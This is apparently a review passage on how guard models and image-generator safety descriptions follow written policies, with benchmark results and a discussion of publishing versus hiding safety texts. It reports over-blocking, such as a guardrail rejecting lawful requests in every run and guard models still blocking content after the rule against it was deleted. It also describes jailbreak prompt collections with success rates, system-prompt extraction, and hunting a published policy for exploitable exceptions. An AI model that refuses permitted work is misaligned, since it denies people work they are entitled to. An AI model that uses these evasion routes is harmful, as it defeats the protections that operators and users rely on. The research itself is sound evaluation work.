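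The SingGuard team noticed that once a model has written an early verdict such as "unsafe", the reasoning that follows may only justify that verdict. They therefore excluded the first word from the reinforcement learning and rewarded the final answer, so that the model would be rewarded for correcting a wrong first verdict. Explanations from guard models in general call for similar caution, since a fluent justification can follow a decision that the policy did not determine.

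*LPG* (2026) makes the explanation easier to check. Its model first infers what the user is trying to do, then selects the relevant rules and gives a verdict that lists the broken rules by number. A moderator can look up those rules, or delete them and see whether the verdict changes.

OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) says that even experienced teams struggle to turn general safety goals into precise rules. In March 2026 the company published six policies for services with teenage users, on subjects such as dangerous challenges, harmful body ideals and romantic roleplay. It offers them as a starting point for developers to adapt.

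AI can also draft the policy. *Open-Domain Safety Policy Construction* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that starts from a short human description of a subject, searches the web and organises what it finds into rules. Guard models that used its policies did better than those given only a definition, and in several subjects they came close to those using policy sections written by experts.

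### How much the details help

In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) counted about 3,000 words in the moderation policy of the social network Bluesky, 9,400 in X's and 26,000 in Meta's. They divided Bluesky's policy into short definitions of each label, the principles behind the rules, and detailed instructions with exceptions. Then they had general-purpose models judge real Bluesky posts using different combinations of these parts.

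With only the 242 words of definitions, the models flagged far more posts than human reviewers did. Adding the detailed instructions roughly halved the number of flagged posts and raised F1 by up to 25%. Bluesky does not publish the rules its human moderators use, so the researchers substituted instructions from Hive, the company whose classifiers automatically apply several of Bluesky's labels.

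Using the full policy instead of the definitions alone slowed Gemma 4, a model with downloadable weights, only a little, from about 61 posts a minute to 49. When the researchers replaced the instructions with examples of past decisions, the best models did about as well, but Gemma 4 judged only about 10 posts a minute.

On a random sample of posts, the best model, Gemini 3.5, reached an F1 score of 0.60, compared with 0.22 for Bluesky's own system. It found two thirds of the violations, and a little over half of the posts it flagged were real violations. Bluesky's system flagged no posts wrongly but found only an eighth of the violations. The sample contained only about 25 violating posts, so a single post changes these numbers noticeably. The researchers labelled the posts themselves, without professional moderators.

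The specialised guard models did worse than the general models they came from:

| Model, on random posts | Share flagged | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4, own categories | 12% | 0.09 | 0.42 | 0.14 |
| Llama Guard 4, Bluesky's policy | 7% | 0.16 | 0.50 | 0.24 |
| Llama 4, Bluesky's policy | 7% | 0.30 | 0.83 | 0.44 |
| Shieldstral, Bluesky's policy | 34% | 0.07 | 0.96 | 0.13 |
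| Mistral, Bluesky's policy | 10% | 0.22 | 0.88 | 0.35 |

Llama Guard 4 did better when given the right policy but still missed half the violations. Its safety training on one set of categories seems to have made it less able to use another. Shieldstral instead flagged a third of all posts, with about 13 false alarms for every real violation.

That is hard to reconcile with the 91.3% Shieldstral scored on its makers' test, but the two tests involve different tasks. In the makers' test, violations were common and the model had to tell one kind of harmful text from another, whereas almost everything on Bluesky is harmless. A 3,000-word policy is also very different from the short questions on which Shieldstral trained. Because Shieldstral returns a score, a platform could raise the threshold above 0.5 to get fewer false alarms, though it would then miss more violations.

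Two capable models can also read the same policy differently. When Gemma 4 called a post rude and Qwen 3.5 called it safe, Gemma 4 tended to cite the definition of rudeness and Qwen 3.5 the exceptions. Two of the researchers reviewed such cases and agreed on the better decision only 40% of the time. The wording allows both readings in these cases, so the choice of model partly determines the interpretation.

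### A verdict compared with guidance

When asked for a medical diagram of a naked body, an image generator with "nudity" in its safety description may add clothes or blur the anatomy, with no indication in the result that it has done so. A guard model can read a rule that permits nudity in medical drawings and allow the diagram. If it blocks the diagram anyway, it produces a verdict that someone can count, check against the policy and reverse.

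But a guard model can only judge a picture, not change it. If the picture is blocked, the user gets nothing, whereas safety guidance still gives them a picture, often close to the one they requested. Guidance can remove only the blood from a slightly bloody scene, while a guard model has to either allow or flag the whole scene. The guard model's verdict also has no effect until other software acts on it, by deleting a post, refusing a prompt or sending the case to a person.

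Guard models don't need access to an image generator's noise estimates, so they also work with the newer, fast models that lack classifier-free guidance. gpt-oss-safeguard reads only text and could check only the prompt, but SingGuard, Shieldstral and Nemotron also accept images. OpenAI runs Safety Reasoner at several points while its image generator and its video generator, Sora 2, are still producing their output, and stops the process if the content breaks the policy.

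A service can use both methods, with guidance to make prohibited images rarer and a guard model to catch the rest. An editor would then have to keep two safety descriptions consistent, the word list used for guidance and the policy read by the guard model. If the policy permits medical nudity but the word list still contains "nudity", the generator may alter a medical diagram before the guard model checks it.

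## Whether rewriting the text changes what is blocked

A developer can check whether a guard model's verdicts follow its text description by making three kinds of edit. Deleting a rule should allow whatever only that rule prohibited, adding a rule should block something new, and reordering the rules should change nothing. For example, when the video-game forum banned accusations against named players, only the verdict on the post about Rook77 should have changed. If the verdicts don't follow the edits, part of the boundary comes from the model's training, and editing the text can't change that part.

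Turk (2026), in *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT*, argues that a prompt full of rules can't completely govern what a language model does. Ordinary accuracy scores don't show how far such a prompt falls short, because a model can judge some posts correctly without reading the rules. An offer to sell a wall hack, for example, breaks almost any forum's rules. Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, tested a simple classifier on DynaBench, a test set for guard models that read policies. The classifier only looks at which words appear and never sees the policy, but it scored 0.98, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

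### Deleting and reordering rules

In *LPG*, researchers tested three models by taking content that broke one or more rules, deleting only those rules, and counting how often the verdict became "safe". They also reordered the rules and measured accuracy again, on the same three models and a fourth.

| Model | F1 with the full policy | "Safe" after removal | Accuracy, original order | Accuracy, reordered |
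|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, a small general model | 27% | 64% | 75.60% | 72.83% |
| Qwen3-4B with reasoning | 55% | 82% | 77.25% | 77.68% |
| DynaGuard-8B, a guard model for custom policies | 57% | 36% | 81.65% | 74.23% |
| GuardReasoner-3B, a reasoning guard model | not tested | not tested | 60.70% | 67.07% |

DynaGuard still blocked 64% of the items after the rule against them was removed. If a forum using it dropped a rule, DynaGuard would still block most of the posts the forum meant to allow.

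The 64% for plain Qwen3-4B probably overstates how well it responds to edits. Its low F1 suggests that it missed many violations even with the full policy, and a model that labels most things safe will also label them safe after an edit. It is fairer to compare DynaGuard with the reasoning version of Qwen3-4B, since their F1 scores were nearly the same. On the removal test, the reasoning model scored 82% and DynaGuard 36%.

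If two rules overlap and the test removes only one, "unsafe" is still the right answer, so some of these results may not be failures. But overlap can't explain most of DynaGuard's result, because the reasoning model labeled 82% of the same items "safe".

DynaGuard seems to need some policy before it will block anything, but the particular rule matters much less. When the researchers removed the whole list of rules, all three models defaulted to "safe" and their F1 dropped below 6%. Wu and colleagues also found that moderation got worse when they removed the policy section on a subject.

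Reordering lowered DynaGuard's accuracy by more than seven points and raised GuardReasoner's by six. Both changes are equally bad for an editor, since the order should not matter. Even the reasoning version of Qwen3-4B, whose accuracy hardly changed, gave consistent verdicts across the orderings only 89% of the time.

The researchers conclude that these models fall back on habits from training, treating a certain kind of content as unsafe and expecting the broken rule to be in a certain place. They also think DynaGuard's specialised training eroded an ability that general models still have. One guard model is weak evidence for that, but Majumdar and colleagues found the same pattern with Llama Guard 4 on all four sets of Bluesky posts they tested.

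### Replacing a rule with its opposite

Deleting a rule leaves the model to infer that the content is now allowed. Sadhu and colleagues made the change explicit by replacing rules with others that require the opposite verdict. Their main test crosses two rules with two situations, as in this made-up example:

| | Company keeps records for 400 days | Company keeps records for 30 days |
|---|---|---|
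| Rule: delete records within 90 days | Violation | Allowed |
| Rule: keep records for at least 90 days | Allowed | Violation |

The correct verdict can't be determined from the rule or the situation alone. A model that guesses at random gets all four cells right 6.25% of the time. A model that ignores the rule never gets all four right, because it gives the same verdict to both cells in a column, and one of them must be wrong.

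The researchers wrote 200 of these sets, covering eight areas of regulation. The LPG model, built to follow whatever policy it receives, got all four cells right in 1% of them. A general model that had to answer immediately scored 0%. The same model scored 74% when it could reason step by step first, but this was tested on only 40 sets. Part of the failure could be poor arithmetic, because the correct answers depend on comparing numbers, which a small model may do badly without writing out the steps.

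A different test of the LPG model points to a deeper problem, which is that the model could find the relevant rule without applying what it said. Sadhu and colleagues replaced the violated rule with a permissive version and changed nothing else. The verdict changed in only 7.1% of cases, even though the model cited the relevant rule's position correctly 91% to 95% of the time.

The citation still lets a moderator notice that the rule permits the post and overturn the verdict, but it isn't evidence that the rule produced the verdict.

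### The same image under different policies

Song, Xu and colleagues (2026) ran this kind of test on images in *PolicyShiftGuard*. Their benchmark, PolicyShiftBench, has 265 images and 28 policies, which combine seven kinds of risk with settings such as medical education, journalism and strict family protection. A medical education policy might allow a picture of a naked body that a family policy blocks. Nearly every image has at least one policy that allows it and one that blocks it, and the full test has 2,000 combinations of image and policy.

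The guard model reads seven policies at a time, one for each kind of risk, and should block the image if any of them prohibits it. Besides F1, the researchers calculated a Policy Shift Score, which uses pairs of cases with the same image but opposite correct answers and counts a pair only if the model gets both right. A model that ignores the policy therefore scores 0%, and one that guesses at random scores about 25%.

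| Model | F1 | Policy Shift Score |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | 19.6% | 1.6% |
| GuardReasoner-VL-3B | 59.2% | 3.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 20.6% | 4.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 49.4% | 27.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 39.8% | 18.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 57.8% | 45.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 70.6% | 50.6% |
| PolicyShiftGuard-7B | 76.9% | 72.1% |

GuardReasoner-VL-3B had a slightly higher F1 than GPT-5.4 but almost never changed its verdict correctly when the policy changed. An editor choosing between them by F1 would pick the model that hardly responds to edits. Claude Sonnet 4.6 also scored below chance on policy changes, which means it tended to give the same answer under both policies.

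Nudity and violence were easier for many models than privacy, brands or regulated goods, where the verdict depends on smaller details and narrower exceptions. To produce the reference answers, three AI models described each image, a majority vote settled disagreements, and fixed rules turned the description into a verdict. People who judged the images without seeing these answers agreed with them 89% of the time, so no model should be expected to reach 100%.

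Song and colleagues trained their own model, PolicyShiftGuard, for this task. It did nearly as well on 12 policies it had not trained on (70.4%) as on the kind it had trained on (73.8%). A smaller version with 3 billion parameters dropped from 79.0% on the familiar kind to 50.5% on the new policies.

### Exceptions and unfamiliar concepts

Real policies are longer than these and have rules that modify one another. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) includes three policies for each of 1,000 conversations between a user and a chatbot. The first has about 16 separate rules. The second adds exceptions and conditions, for a total of about 29 rules. The third has about 33, all rewritten in terms of invented concepts that the policy defines, so that a model can't rely on what it learned about safety in training.

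The model must name every rule that the conversation breaks, usually five to seven, and no others. The table shows how often models got the whole set right:

| Model | Separate rules | With exceptions | With invented concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 54.0% | 35.3% | 12.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 58.1% | 30.4% | 13.7% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 38.6% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, one rule at a time | 46.5% | 42.3% | 8.0% |

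Requiring a correct judgment on every rule is a much stricter test than asking whether to allow or block. If GPT-5.5's errors on different rules were independent, 96.2% accuracy on each would produce its 54% on 16 rules. The same accuracy would produce about 33% on 29 rules, close to the actual 35.3%, so the longer list alone could explain the first drop. The invented concepts did make individual rules harder, since 12.9% on 33 rules corresponds to about 94% accuracy on each.

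If a conversation breaks six rules, a service can block it after finding any one of them. But an editor who wants to know what a change will do needs to know all six, because deleting one rule should leave the conversation blocked under the other five. A guard model that names the wrong rules will mislead anyone trying to work out why it is still blocked.

OpenAI's guard model did far better when it checked conversations against one rule at a time, with the relevant exceptions already attached. So it can apply a rule and its exception, but it misses them in a long document. But someone has to match the exceptions to their rules first, and checking a single conversation this way can take more than thirty calls to the model.

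Zhang and colleagues also examined why models made mistakes. With separate rules, GPT-5.5 sometimes matched a keyword without checking who was speaking, so it treated a claim the chatbot had only quoted or denied as the chatbot's own. With exceptions, a common mistake was to apply one because a single phrase seemed to fit, even though the rest of the conversation ruled it out. An editor who adds an exception therefore risks allowing more than intended.

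The scores exclude the 7.9% of cases in which GPT-5.5 declined to answer. The researchers did not test human reviewers on the same task, so it is unclear how many rules a careful person would get wrong. No scores seem to be public for the stronger models released since June 2026.

### Generators that ignore the wording

As with guard models, the text can matter less than it appears to in self-debiasing, which steers a language model away from a short description. The method lowers toxicity when the description names toxic language. In *Debiasing should be Good and Bad*, Morabito, Kabbara and Emami (2023) replaced "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable language" with "polite, respectful, or reasonable language" and reversed five other descriptions in the same way. With these replacements, the method should suppress politeness and make the output worse.

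They compared it with a method of their own, which simply instructs the model to be polite and kind, or in the reversed version to be rude and hateful. Both methods continued 1,200 prompts chosen for their toxicity. The table gives the share of continuations that Perspective API flagged, averaged over six unwanted qualities:

| Text | Self-debiasing, GPT-2 | Direct instruction, GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|
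| Method not used | 22.2% | 11.9% |
| Intended text | 9.7% | 7.2% |
| Opposite text | 13.0% | 32.6% |
| Random letters | 15.8% | 13.4% |
| Blank | 19.0% | 10.5% |

Self-debiasing kept about three quarters of its usual benefit when the description was replaced with one that meant the opposite, and about half when it was replaced with random letters. Someone who tested only the intended description would attribute the entire improvement to its wording.

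GPT-3 did respond to the reversed instruction, and its output became much more toxic. The same method failed the reversal test on GPT-2, at least partly because the older model handled opposites badly, so the GPT-2 result is a poor guide to current language models. The test would be easy to repeat on an image generator by putting random letters in the safety description and measuring how much of the reduction remains.

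Training can also make a generator stop responding to a text that once worked, as Shin and colleagues found with their four versions of an image model trained against nudity. The table shows how often the detector found no nudity in pictures made from 95 adversarial prompts, with and without Safe Latent Diffusion:

| Version | Training alone | With the text added | With a learned embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
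| Most heavily altered | 89.7% | 94.7% | 100% |
| Second | 92.6% | 93.7% | 97.9% |
| Third | 71.6% | 71.6% | 98.9% |
| Most lightly altered | 44.2% | 48.4% | 93.7% |

Adding or deleting "nudity" in any of these versions would have almost no effect on what is blocked, although the program would accept the edit and display the new text.

The learned embedding is the list of numbers that replaced the words. Shin and colleagues made it from 77 nude images by adjusting the numbers until the model used them to produce that kind of image, which took about 15 minutes. An editor can't reword the embedding. It also made the protected pictures less like the original model's. In the third version, the similarity fell from 0.74 with the text to 0.63 with the embedding.

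A text of only four items ("bleeding, suffering, with a gun, and horror") still had a large effect against violence in the most lightly altered version, so whether an edit works can depend on the subject as well as the model.

### What makes models follow edits

Training a model on altered policies helps it handle changes to its rules, but the kind of alteration matters. Each of LPG's training examples had a new list of 4 to 10 rules in random order. When the rules in DynaBench were shuffled and some of the violated ones were deleted, LPG's accuracy fell by less than 2 points, compared with 12 for the smaller version of DynaGuard.

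But by their description, every unsafe example in the training data came with the rule it broke. A model could therefore learn to recognise unsafe content without the list and use the list only to find the number of the matching rule. This may be why the LPG model cited permissive rules as though they were prohibitions in Sadhu and colleagues' test.

Song and colleagues' results also suggest that shuffling is not enough. Presenting policies in random order with random labels raised the 7-billion-parameter model's F1 by 7 points, but lowered its Policy Shift Score on unfamiliar policies by almost 10. They got the large improvement by training on pairs, in which the image stays the same and one policy blocks it while the other allows it. The training penalises the model by this amount:

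penalty = max(0, m − [s(block) − s(allow)])

Here s(block) and s(allow) are the model's scores for "unsafe" under the blocking and permissive policies, and m is the gap the researchers want between them. Suppose m is 0.5 and the model scores the image 0.9 and 0.8, respectively. The gap is 0.1, so the penalty is 0.4. Recognising that the picture contains nudity doesn't reduce the penalty, because it raises both scores equally. With the same extra examples but without this penalty, the model's F1 was 59% instead of 77%.

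*SingGuard* took a similar approach, widening rules, narrowing them or adding exemptions, then working out the correct verdict again for the same content. Its model was 74% accurate under the changed rules, compared with 65% for a general model of similar design.

Reasoning before the verdict usually helps too. It raised Qwen3-4B's result on the rule-removal test from 64% to 82%. More reasoning also helped GPT-5.5 on SafePyramid, mostly on the policies with invented concepts. On PolicyShiftBench, reasoning raised the Policy Shift Score of a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model from 19% to 30%, but it also increased the time per verdict from about a tenth of a second to 13 seconds.

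PolicyShiftGuard is an exception. Song and colleagues also trained versions that reason first, and these did worse than the versions that answer immediately. The two kinds were trained differently, so reasoning itself may not be why the first kind did worse. The comparison still shows that a model that answers immediately can follow policy changes fairly well if it is trained to.

### What to test after an edit

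Anyone who changes the text should test the new version on the model that will use it. *Jev-Guard* shows why one overall score is not enough. It kept the model the same, edited five kinds of rule, and prepared 30 cases whose verdict should change and 30 whose verdict should not.

The model labels each case "compliant" or "violation" and, in a separate output, "safe" or "unsafe". The compliance label was correct on all 30 unchanged cases but only 21 of the 30 changed ones, while the safety label was correct on 24 of the unchanged cases and all of the changed ones. When the developers shortened the data retention limit from 90 days to 30, the model still labeled all six newly prohibited cases "compliant". It correctly labeled them "unsafe", but it gave the same label to keeping data for 14 days, which both versions of the rule allow.

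After the developers split one category into more specific ones, the model classified 20 of 24 actions correctly. That average hides the edit's complete failure, because the four errors were on the only four actions that needed the new categories. Just reversing the order of the category names lowered accuracy from 96% to 75%.

A useful set of tests would therefore include:

1. **Cases that should change.** For a new rule, these are items that only it prohibits. For a deleted rule, they are items that only it prohibited. The editor should write down the expected verdicts before running the model.
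2. **Cases that should stay the same.** *Same Operation, Different Permission* (2026) recommends choosing a set of legitimate requests in advance, such as routine refunds, and requiring the system to go on allowing them whatever else improves. In its tests of guardrails for AI agents, one setup blocked every forbidden action but also rejected lawful requests in every run.
3. **Cases near an exception.** These should include some that mention the exception's subject without qualifying for it.
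4. **The same policy in a different order.** Any verdict that changes shows that the model is responding to position.
5. **For a generator, a meaningless text.** If random letters remove nearly as much as the safety description does, the wording is doing little. Each comparison should use the same prompt and the same starting noise.

A model that passes 30 out of 30 cases could still have a true failure rate as high as about 10%, at the usual 95% confidence. Lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 cases without an error.

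*VeriWeave Govern* (2026) recommends giving each version of a policy its own identifier and storing that identifier with every decision. The identifier is a hash, a short code calculated from the text that changes if anyone alters a word. An editor can then replay old decisions under the new policy and see which ones change. The record should also include the model's name, because replacing the model can change what is blocked even if the text stays the same.

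## What publishing the text gains and what it costs

A safety description is short enough for an operator to publish on a web page. Publishing it lets users and researchers see what the system is supposed to block, but people who want the blocked content can see this too.

### What outsiders can do with a published text

Publishing the text lets outsiders find mistakes. One list meant to suppress nudity includes "Sexual Orientation", and readers can object to that only because the researchers printed the list. Schramowski and colleagues published both their default description and the search phrases behind I2P, so outsiders can see how closely the benchmark follows the description.

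A series of published versions also shows when a rule changed. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (Neumann, Pi and Singh, 2026) studies system prompts, the standing instructions an operator gives a chatbot before a conversation starts. System prompts cover more than a safety description does, including the chatbot's role and tone, but they often contain rules on prohibited content. Anthropic publishes the system prompts for its chatbot Claude, and within months it went from allowing creative writing with sexual or violent themes, within limits, to prohibiting graphic versions of it. A novelist whose scene Claude suddenly refused could look up the change.

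Users of image generators have less evidence of a safety boundary, because the generator steers the image instead of refusing the request. Someone who asks for a wartime field hospital and gets a tidy ward can't tell whether the generator misunderstood the prompt or steered away from "blood" and "suffering". If the description is published, they can see which terms might have affected the image. Safe Stable Diffusion attaches a record of the text to each image, which would help more if the service passed it on.

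Steering is also well suited to censorship because users see no refusal. A government or company could add the name of a protest movement to the description, and users might receive plausible pictures of something else. Schramowski and colleagues acknowledge that others could use techniques like theirs to censor generative models. They urge everyone who uses their method to "transparently state which contents are being suppressed".

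Nothing enforces this request, and a censor could publish a harmless list while running a different one. But outsiders can at least check a published list against what the generator produces. If the generator keeps failing to show the movement and the list doesn't mention it, they have grounds to ask the operator why.

### Why a readable text is not evidence of behaviour

A published text shows what its author intended, which may differ from what the system does. *Prompt Governance?* (Neumann, Sargeant and Singh, 2026) reviewed 287 papers that make claims about system prompts and similar instructions. The claims often contradict one another. Some papers report that such instructions reduce unsafe output, while others report that models lose track of them in long conversations or follow lower-priority instructions instead.

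The researchers warn that a regulator who relies on inspecting the wording risks "regulating what is legible rather than what is operational". They call this a compliance illusion, in which a prompt suggests that the system follows a principle when it does not reliably do so.

Safe Latent Diffusion can easily give the false impression that its safety text is in effect, because the program still displays the full text when a developer has switched the guidance off. Conversely, a forum's published policy could look more permissive than its actual moderation if the forum used DynaGuard, which often kept blocking content after a rule was removed.

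Governments have nevertheless begun to treat disclosed prompts as evidence. A US executive order of July 2025 allows companies that sell language models to federal agencies to disclose documents such as the system prompt to show that a model is ideologically neutral. *Prompt Governance?* notes that the official guidance, issued that December, does not specify how to test whether the prompt has the intended effect.

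The European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, also from July 2025, takes a better approach for the most advanced models by giving the system prompt to the teams that evaluate them, who can compare its wording with the model's behaviour. But the code doesn't require a change log or a new evaluation after an edit, so the evaluators' copy may soon be out of date.

A useful disclosure would therefore include the version of the text, the model that uses it and the results of tests on that combination. For an image generator, it would also include the strength settings. Singapore's 2025 draft guidance on safety testing covers part of this by proposing tests of how system prompts affect over-filtering and data disclosure.

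### The case for secrecy

Operators want to keep their instructions private so that competitors can't copy them and users can't identify the safety rules and work around them. Most companies that offer chatbots keep their system prompts confidential, and some instruct the chatbot never to reveal them.

Neumann, Turk and colleagues write in *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* that some volunteer moderators may not want to disclose the instructions they give a model, because they worry about "easier circumvention". The researchers credit this point to *Who Controls the Conversation?*, but that survey questioned users, so it doesn't show how common the worry is among moderators. The worry is still reasonable, because the moderators of the video-game forum should expect a cheat seller to read the rules before posting.

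Neumann and colleagues surveyed 109 English-speaking people and found that 68% definitely wanted some transparency about system prompts, while another 21% wanted it in certain situations. One participant became curious about the hidden instructions whenever an AI refused an innocent request. But 73% considered security risks a valid argument against publishing the prompts, and 57% said the same of potential misuse.

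So most participants wanted disclosure even though they recognised its risks. The survey asked about system prompts in general, so it is only indirect evidence about safety descriptions. But when participants chose particular topics to see, they chose compliance and safety most often.

Chatbot system prompts are also hard to keep secret. Neumann and colleagues gathered many of the 1,309 system prompts in their study from public collections, including a set of leaked prompts that about 11,500 GitHub users had starred. The studies reviewed in *Prompt Governance?* report high success rates at extracting system prompts from a range of models, although some defences reduce the leakage.

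A safety description for an image generator should be harder to extract, because the generator can't recite it. A guard model that returns only a verdict also reveals little. A guard model that writes out its reasoning may quote the policy, so a service that wants to keep the policy secret has another reason not to show users the raw reasoning.

People who worry about circumvention often treat three separate weaknesses as one. Someone who runs the model can remove the text, some prompts produce forbidden content without resembling the text, and a reader can look for what the text leaves out. Only the third requires access to the text.

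### Removing or reversing the text

Anyone who runs an open model can replace its safety description with an empty string. Schramowski and colleagues also warn that someone could reverse the direction of the guidance and build a model that produces mainly inappropriate content. Keeping the description secret would prevent neither, because a person can delete a text without reading it, and someone who wants violent pictures can think of the word "violence" without a published list.

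Operators can switch off protections too, and then it makes no difference whether the text is published or hidden. Schramowski and colleagues gave the image generator on the website Lexica prompts whose results Stable Diffusion's safety checker would withhold. The site produced the pictures, apparently without restriction.

### Prompts that get past the text

Many prompts lead to forbidden pictures without any attempt at evasion, as the mostly harmless wording of the I2P prompts shows. Researchers have also built collections of prompts specifically to defeat safety measures. Qi, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *SafeGuider*, tested both kinds on Stable Diffusion 1.4. They made three images per prompt and used NudeNet to detect sexual content. The table gives the success rates for two settings of Safe Latent Diffusion and for ESD, which erases a concept from the model's weights:

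| Prompts | Medium | Max | ESD |
|---|---|---|---|
| I2P, sexual category (ordinary user prompts) | 55% | 49% | 32% |
| META, sexual category | 33% | 16% | 21% |
| SneakyPrompt | 82% | 53% | 39% |
| MMA-Diffusion | 91% | 85% | 51% |
| P4D | 97% | 91% | 78% |
| Ring-A-Bell, sexual category | 100% | 81% | 85% |

With Medium, NudeNet found 4% to 24% more nudity on MMA-Diffusion, P4D and Ring-A-Bell than it did without the safety description. Max removed 29% to 43% of the nudity on these three collections, compared with 76% on META.

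The description worked better against other harms, such as violence and hate. Attack success rates for these harms ranged from 9% to 66% at Medium and from 3% to 16% at Max, and Ring-A-Bell was again the hardest collection to block.

These numbers are more reliable for comparing methods within one test than as absolute rates. On P4D, Yoon and colleagues measured 74% for Max instead of 91%. In Chang and colleagues' test, only 30% of attacks succeeded against a fixed negative prompt. Qi and colleagues were also promoting their own defence, SafeGuider, which uses a trained recogniser to check the encoded prompt. It missed at most 5.5% of the prompts in any collection, but its training data included other prompts from META and MMA-Diffusion.

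Newer generators don't clearly solve the problem. When Xue and colleagues tested SAFREE, it helped on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large but backfired on FLUX Dev. They also tested a trained correction on FLUX Dev with adversarial prompts, and it was less reliable when applied at the text encoder than in the middle of the network, where text and image information mix. A written description enters through the text encoder, so it may have the same difficulty, though they didn't test one.

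Hiding the boundary in trained weights did not stop evasion either. ESD leaves no safety description to read in the running system, but between 21% and 85% of the prompts still succeeded. OpenAI's moderation service, a trained classifier, let through between 26% and 97% of the prompts in the same six collections. The moderation figure is a looser measure because it counts every prompt that passes the filter, whether or not it produces an unsafe picture.

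### Reading the text for its gaps

Publication does help someone looking for omissions. A reader of the forum's policy can see that it bans selling cheats but doesn't mention selling accounts. If a policy permits nudity for medical purposes, a reader knows which purpose to claim. That claim could work, since GPT-5.5 sometimes applied an exception because a single phrase seemed to fit.

Publishing the text is probably riskier for a detailed written policy than for a word list. Most people would guess that an image generator's list includes "nudity" and "violence", but few could guess the exact conditions of an exception in a thirty-rule policy. Someone with the same model could also use the published text to set up a copy of the system and practise getting around it without the operator seeing.

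It is much less clear how often publication would turn a failed attempt into a successful one. Qi and colleagues tested attackers who knew exactly how SafeGuider works, and one of the approaches left the success rate on P4D unchanged at 0.46%. But SafeGuider's boundary is in a trained recogniser, so these attackers had no list of rules to search for omissions.

A direct test would have two groups try to get past the same system, with only one group allowed to read the safety description. Neither Qi and colleagues nor Xue and colleagues made this comparison. The test is worth running with both a short word list and a long policy, because the results could differ considerably.

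Well-meaning readers can also find gaps in the text and report them. The operator can then close the gaps by editing the text, which is much quicker than retraining a classifier. Publication could make a system safer over time if the operator responds to these reports, but otherwise it mostly helps people who want to exploit the gaps.

### Hosted and downloadable systems

The default description in Safe Latent Diffusion is part of the public code, so anyone who downloads the program can read it, and publishing it elsewhere adds almost no risk. Outsiders can also generate a picture with and without the description and compare the results.

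A company that runs the model on its own servers can write a different description and keep it private. Its users can't delete the text, but they also can't run that comparison. Disclosure is therefore most valuable for hosted systems, which are also the systems where keeping the text secret can offer some protection.

Hiding the boundary gives only partial protection, because users can learn about it from the system's responses. *Disciplined Diffusion* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) points out that each time a filter blocks or allows a request, it helps attackers find where the boundary lies. A hosted service can make this harder by limiting repeated attempts. The paper proposes editing only the harmful region of a picture, so that the user always receives an image instead of a clear refusal.

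If a service doesn't mark the pictures it alters, honest users can't tell that a picture was changed, which also makes hidden censorship possible. The service could publish its safety description and leave the altered pictures unmarked. Everyone would then know what it might suppress, and attackers would still get no clear signal from each attempt. However, users would not learn why a particular picture came out differently.

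Operators can also disclose the text in stages. Neumann and colleagues suggest a short summary for users, with full details in the settings. Operators could also publish a summary and give the complete text only to outside evaluators, much as the European code does. This seems a reasonable compromise for a long policy with many exceptions. A list of twenty ordinary words contains so little worth hiding that the service might as well publish all of it.

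The published text should also match the text given to the model. Neumann, Turk and colleagues warn that a community may put its rules into a separate prompt that members can't see, or reword them because the model misinterprets them. Members could then be debating rules that differ from the ones the model applies.

### The text as one layer

A service can reduce the drawbacks of publishing the text by using other safeguards as well. For example, it can add the safety checker or start from a model trained on filtered data.

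Qi and colleagues' results suggest that safety guidance and the checker can make up for each other's weaknesses. On the sexual prompts in Ring-A-Bell, 81% of attacks succeeded against Max, but only 7% got past the checker. On the other Ring-A-Bell prompts, 16% succeeded against Max and 94% got past the checker. If the two failed independently, using both would let through about 6% of the sexual prompts and 15% of the others.

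On MMA-Diffusion, the same calculation gives 45%, so two layers can still provide weak protection. The true rates could also be higher, because the checker may miss a picture that safety guidance has only partly cleaned up. Qi and colleagues did not test the two layers together.

With a checker in place, someone who finds a gap in the published text still has to get the picture past it. But the checker can black out a picture for reasons the description doesn't explain. A service that publishes its safety description should therefore say what its other safeguards look for, even if it keeps their technical details private.

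## Who should be able to edit the text

Anyone with the access an operator needs to close a gap in a safety description can also remove a protection or insert a political opinion.

Deciding who can edit the text matters most on a hosted service, where the operator controls access to it. When people run the software themselves, nobody can restrict who edits it.

### Four possible editors

The model's developer can set the same minimum safety rules for every product that uses the model, and can test new wording before thousands of services depend on it. If those rules fail, regulators and injured people have one company to hold responsible. *Policy-as-Prompt* (Palla, Redondo García and colleagues, 2025) points out that responsibility becomes harder to trace when policy writers, prompt engineers and a model provider all contribute to a decision. But a developer's mistake reaches every product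 at once, and the developer knows little about any particular forum or classroom that uses the model.

The company that deploys the model knows the setting in which the model is used. The operators of the video-game forum, for example, know what a wall hack is and that members sometimes accuse one another falsely. A developer writing one policy for everybody would probably not think of a rule for either. But the company's interests can differ from its users'. A games publisher that runs its own forum might be tempted to ban complaints about its prices.

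Users have a strong claim to set the limits on content that affects only them. The artist and the four-year-old in Schramowski and colleagues' example need different limits from the same image generator. The four-year-old shouldn't be able to edit the text, so a parent or school would have to choose the child's limits. Users' claim is much weaker when a picture can hurt someone else. If users could edit the text, a teenager could allow fake nudes of a classmate, who would have no access to the settings.

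The affected community, or the public, can argue that the norms belong to them. People who share a language and a history can judge better than a distant company which gestures are obscene or which words are insults. They would also catch some mistakes, probably including "Sexual Orientation" in the list against nudity. But communities disagree among themselves, and a majority could vote to suppress pictures of a minority. Someone also has to put the community's decision into words and enter them in the system.

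### Layered authority

Many services already divide the right to edit among several parties. A chatbot may receive instructions from the developer of the underlying model, then the company that built the service, then the user. Neumann, Turk and colleagues call this a prompt stack. The model should follow a later instruction only if it is compatible with the earlier ones, so a community that writes a moderation prompt is "adding one instruction to a possibly unaligned hierarchy".

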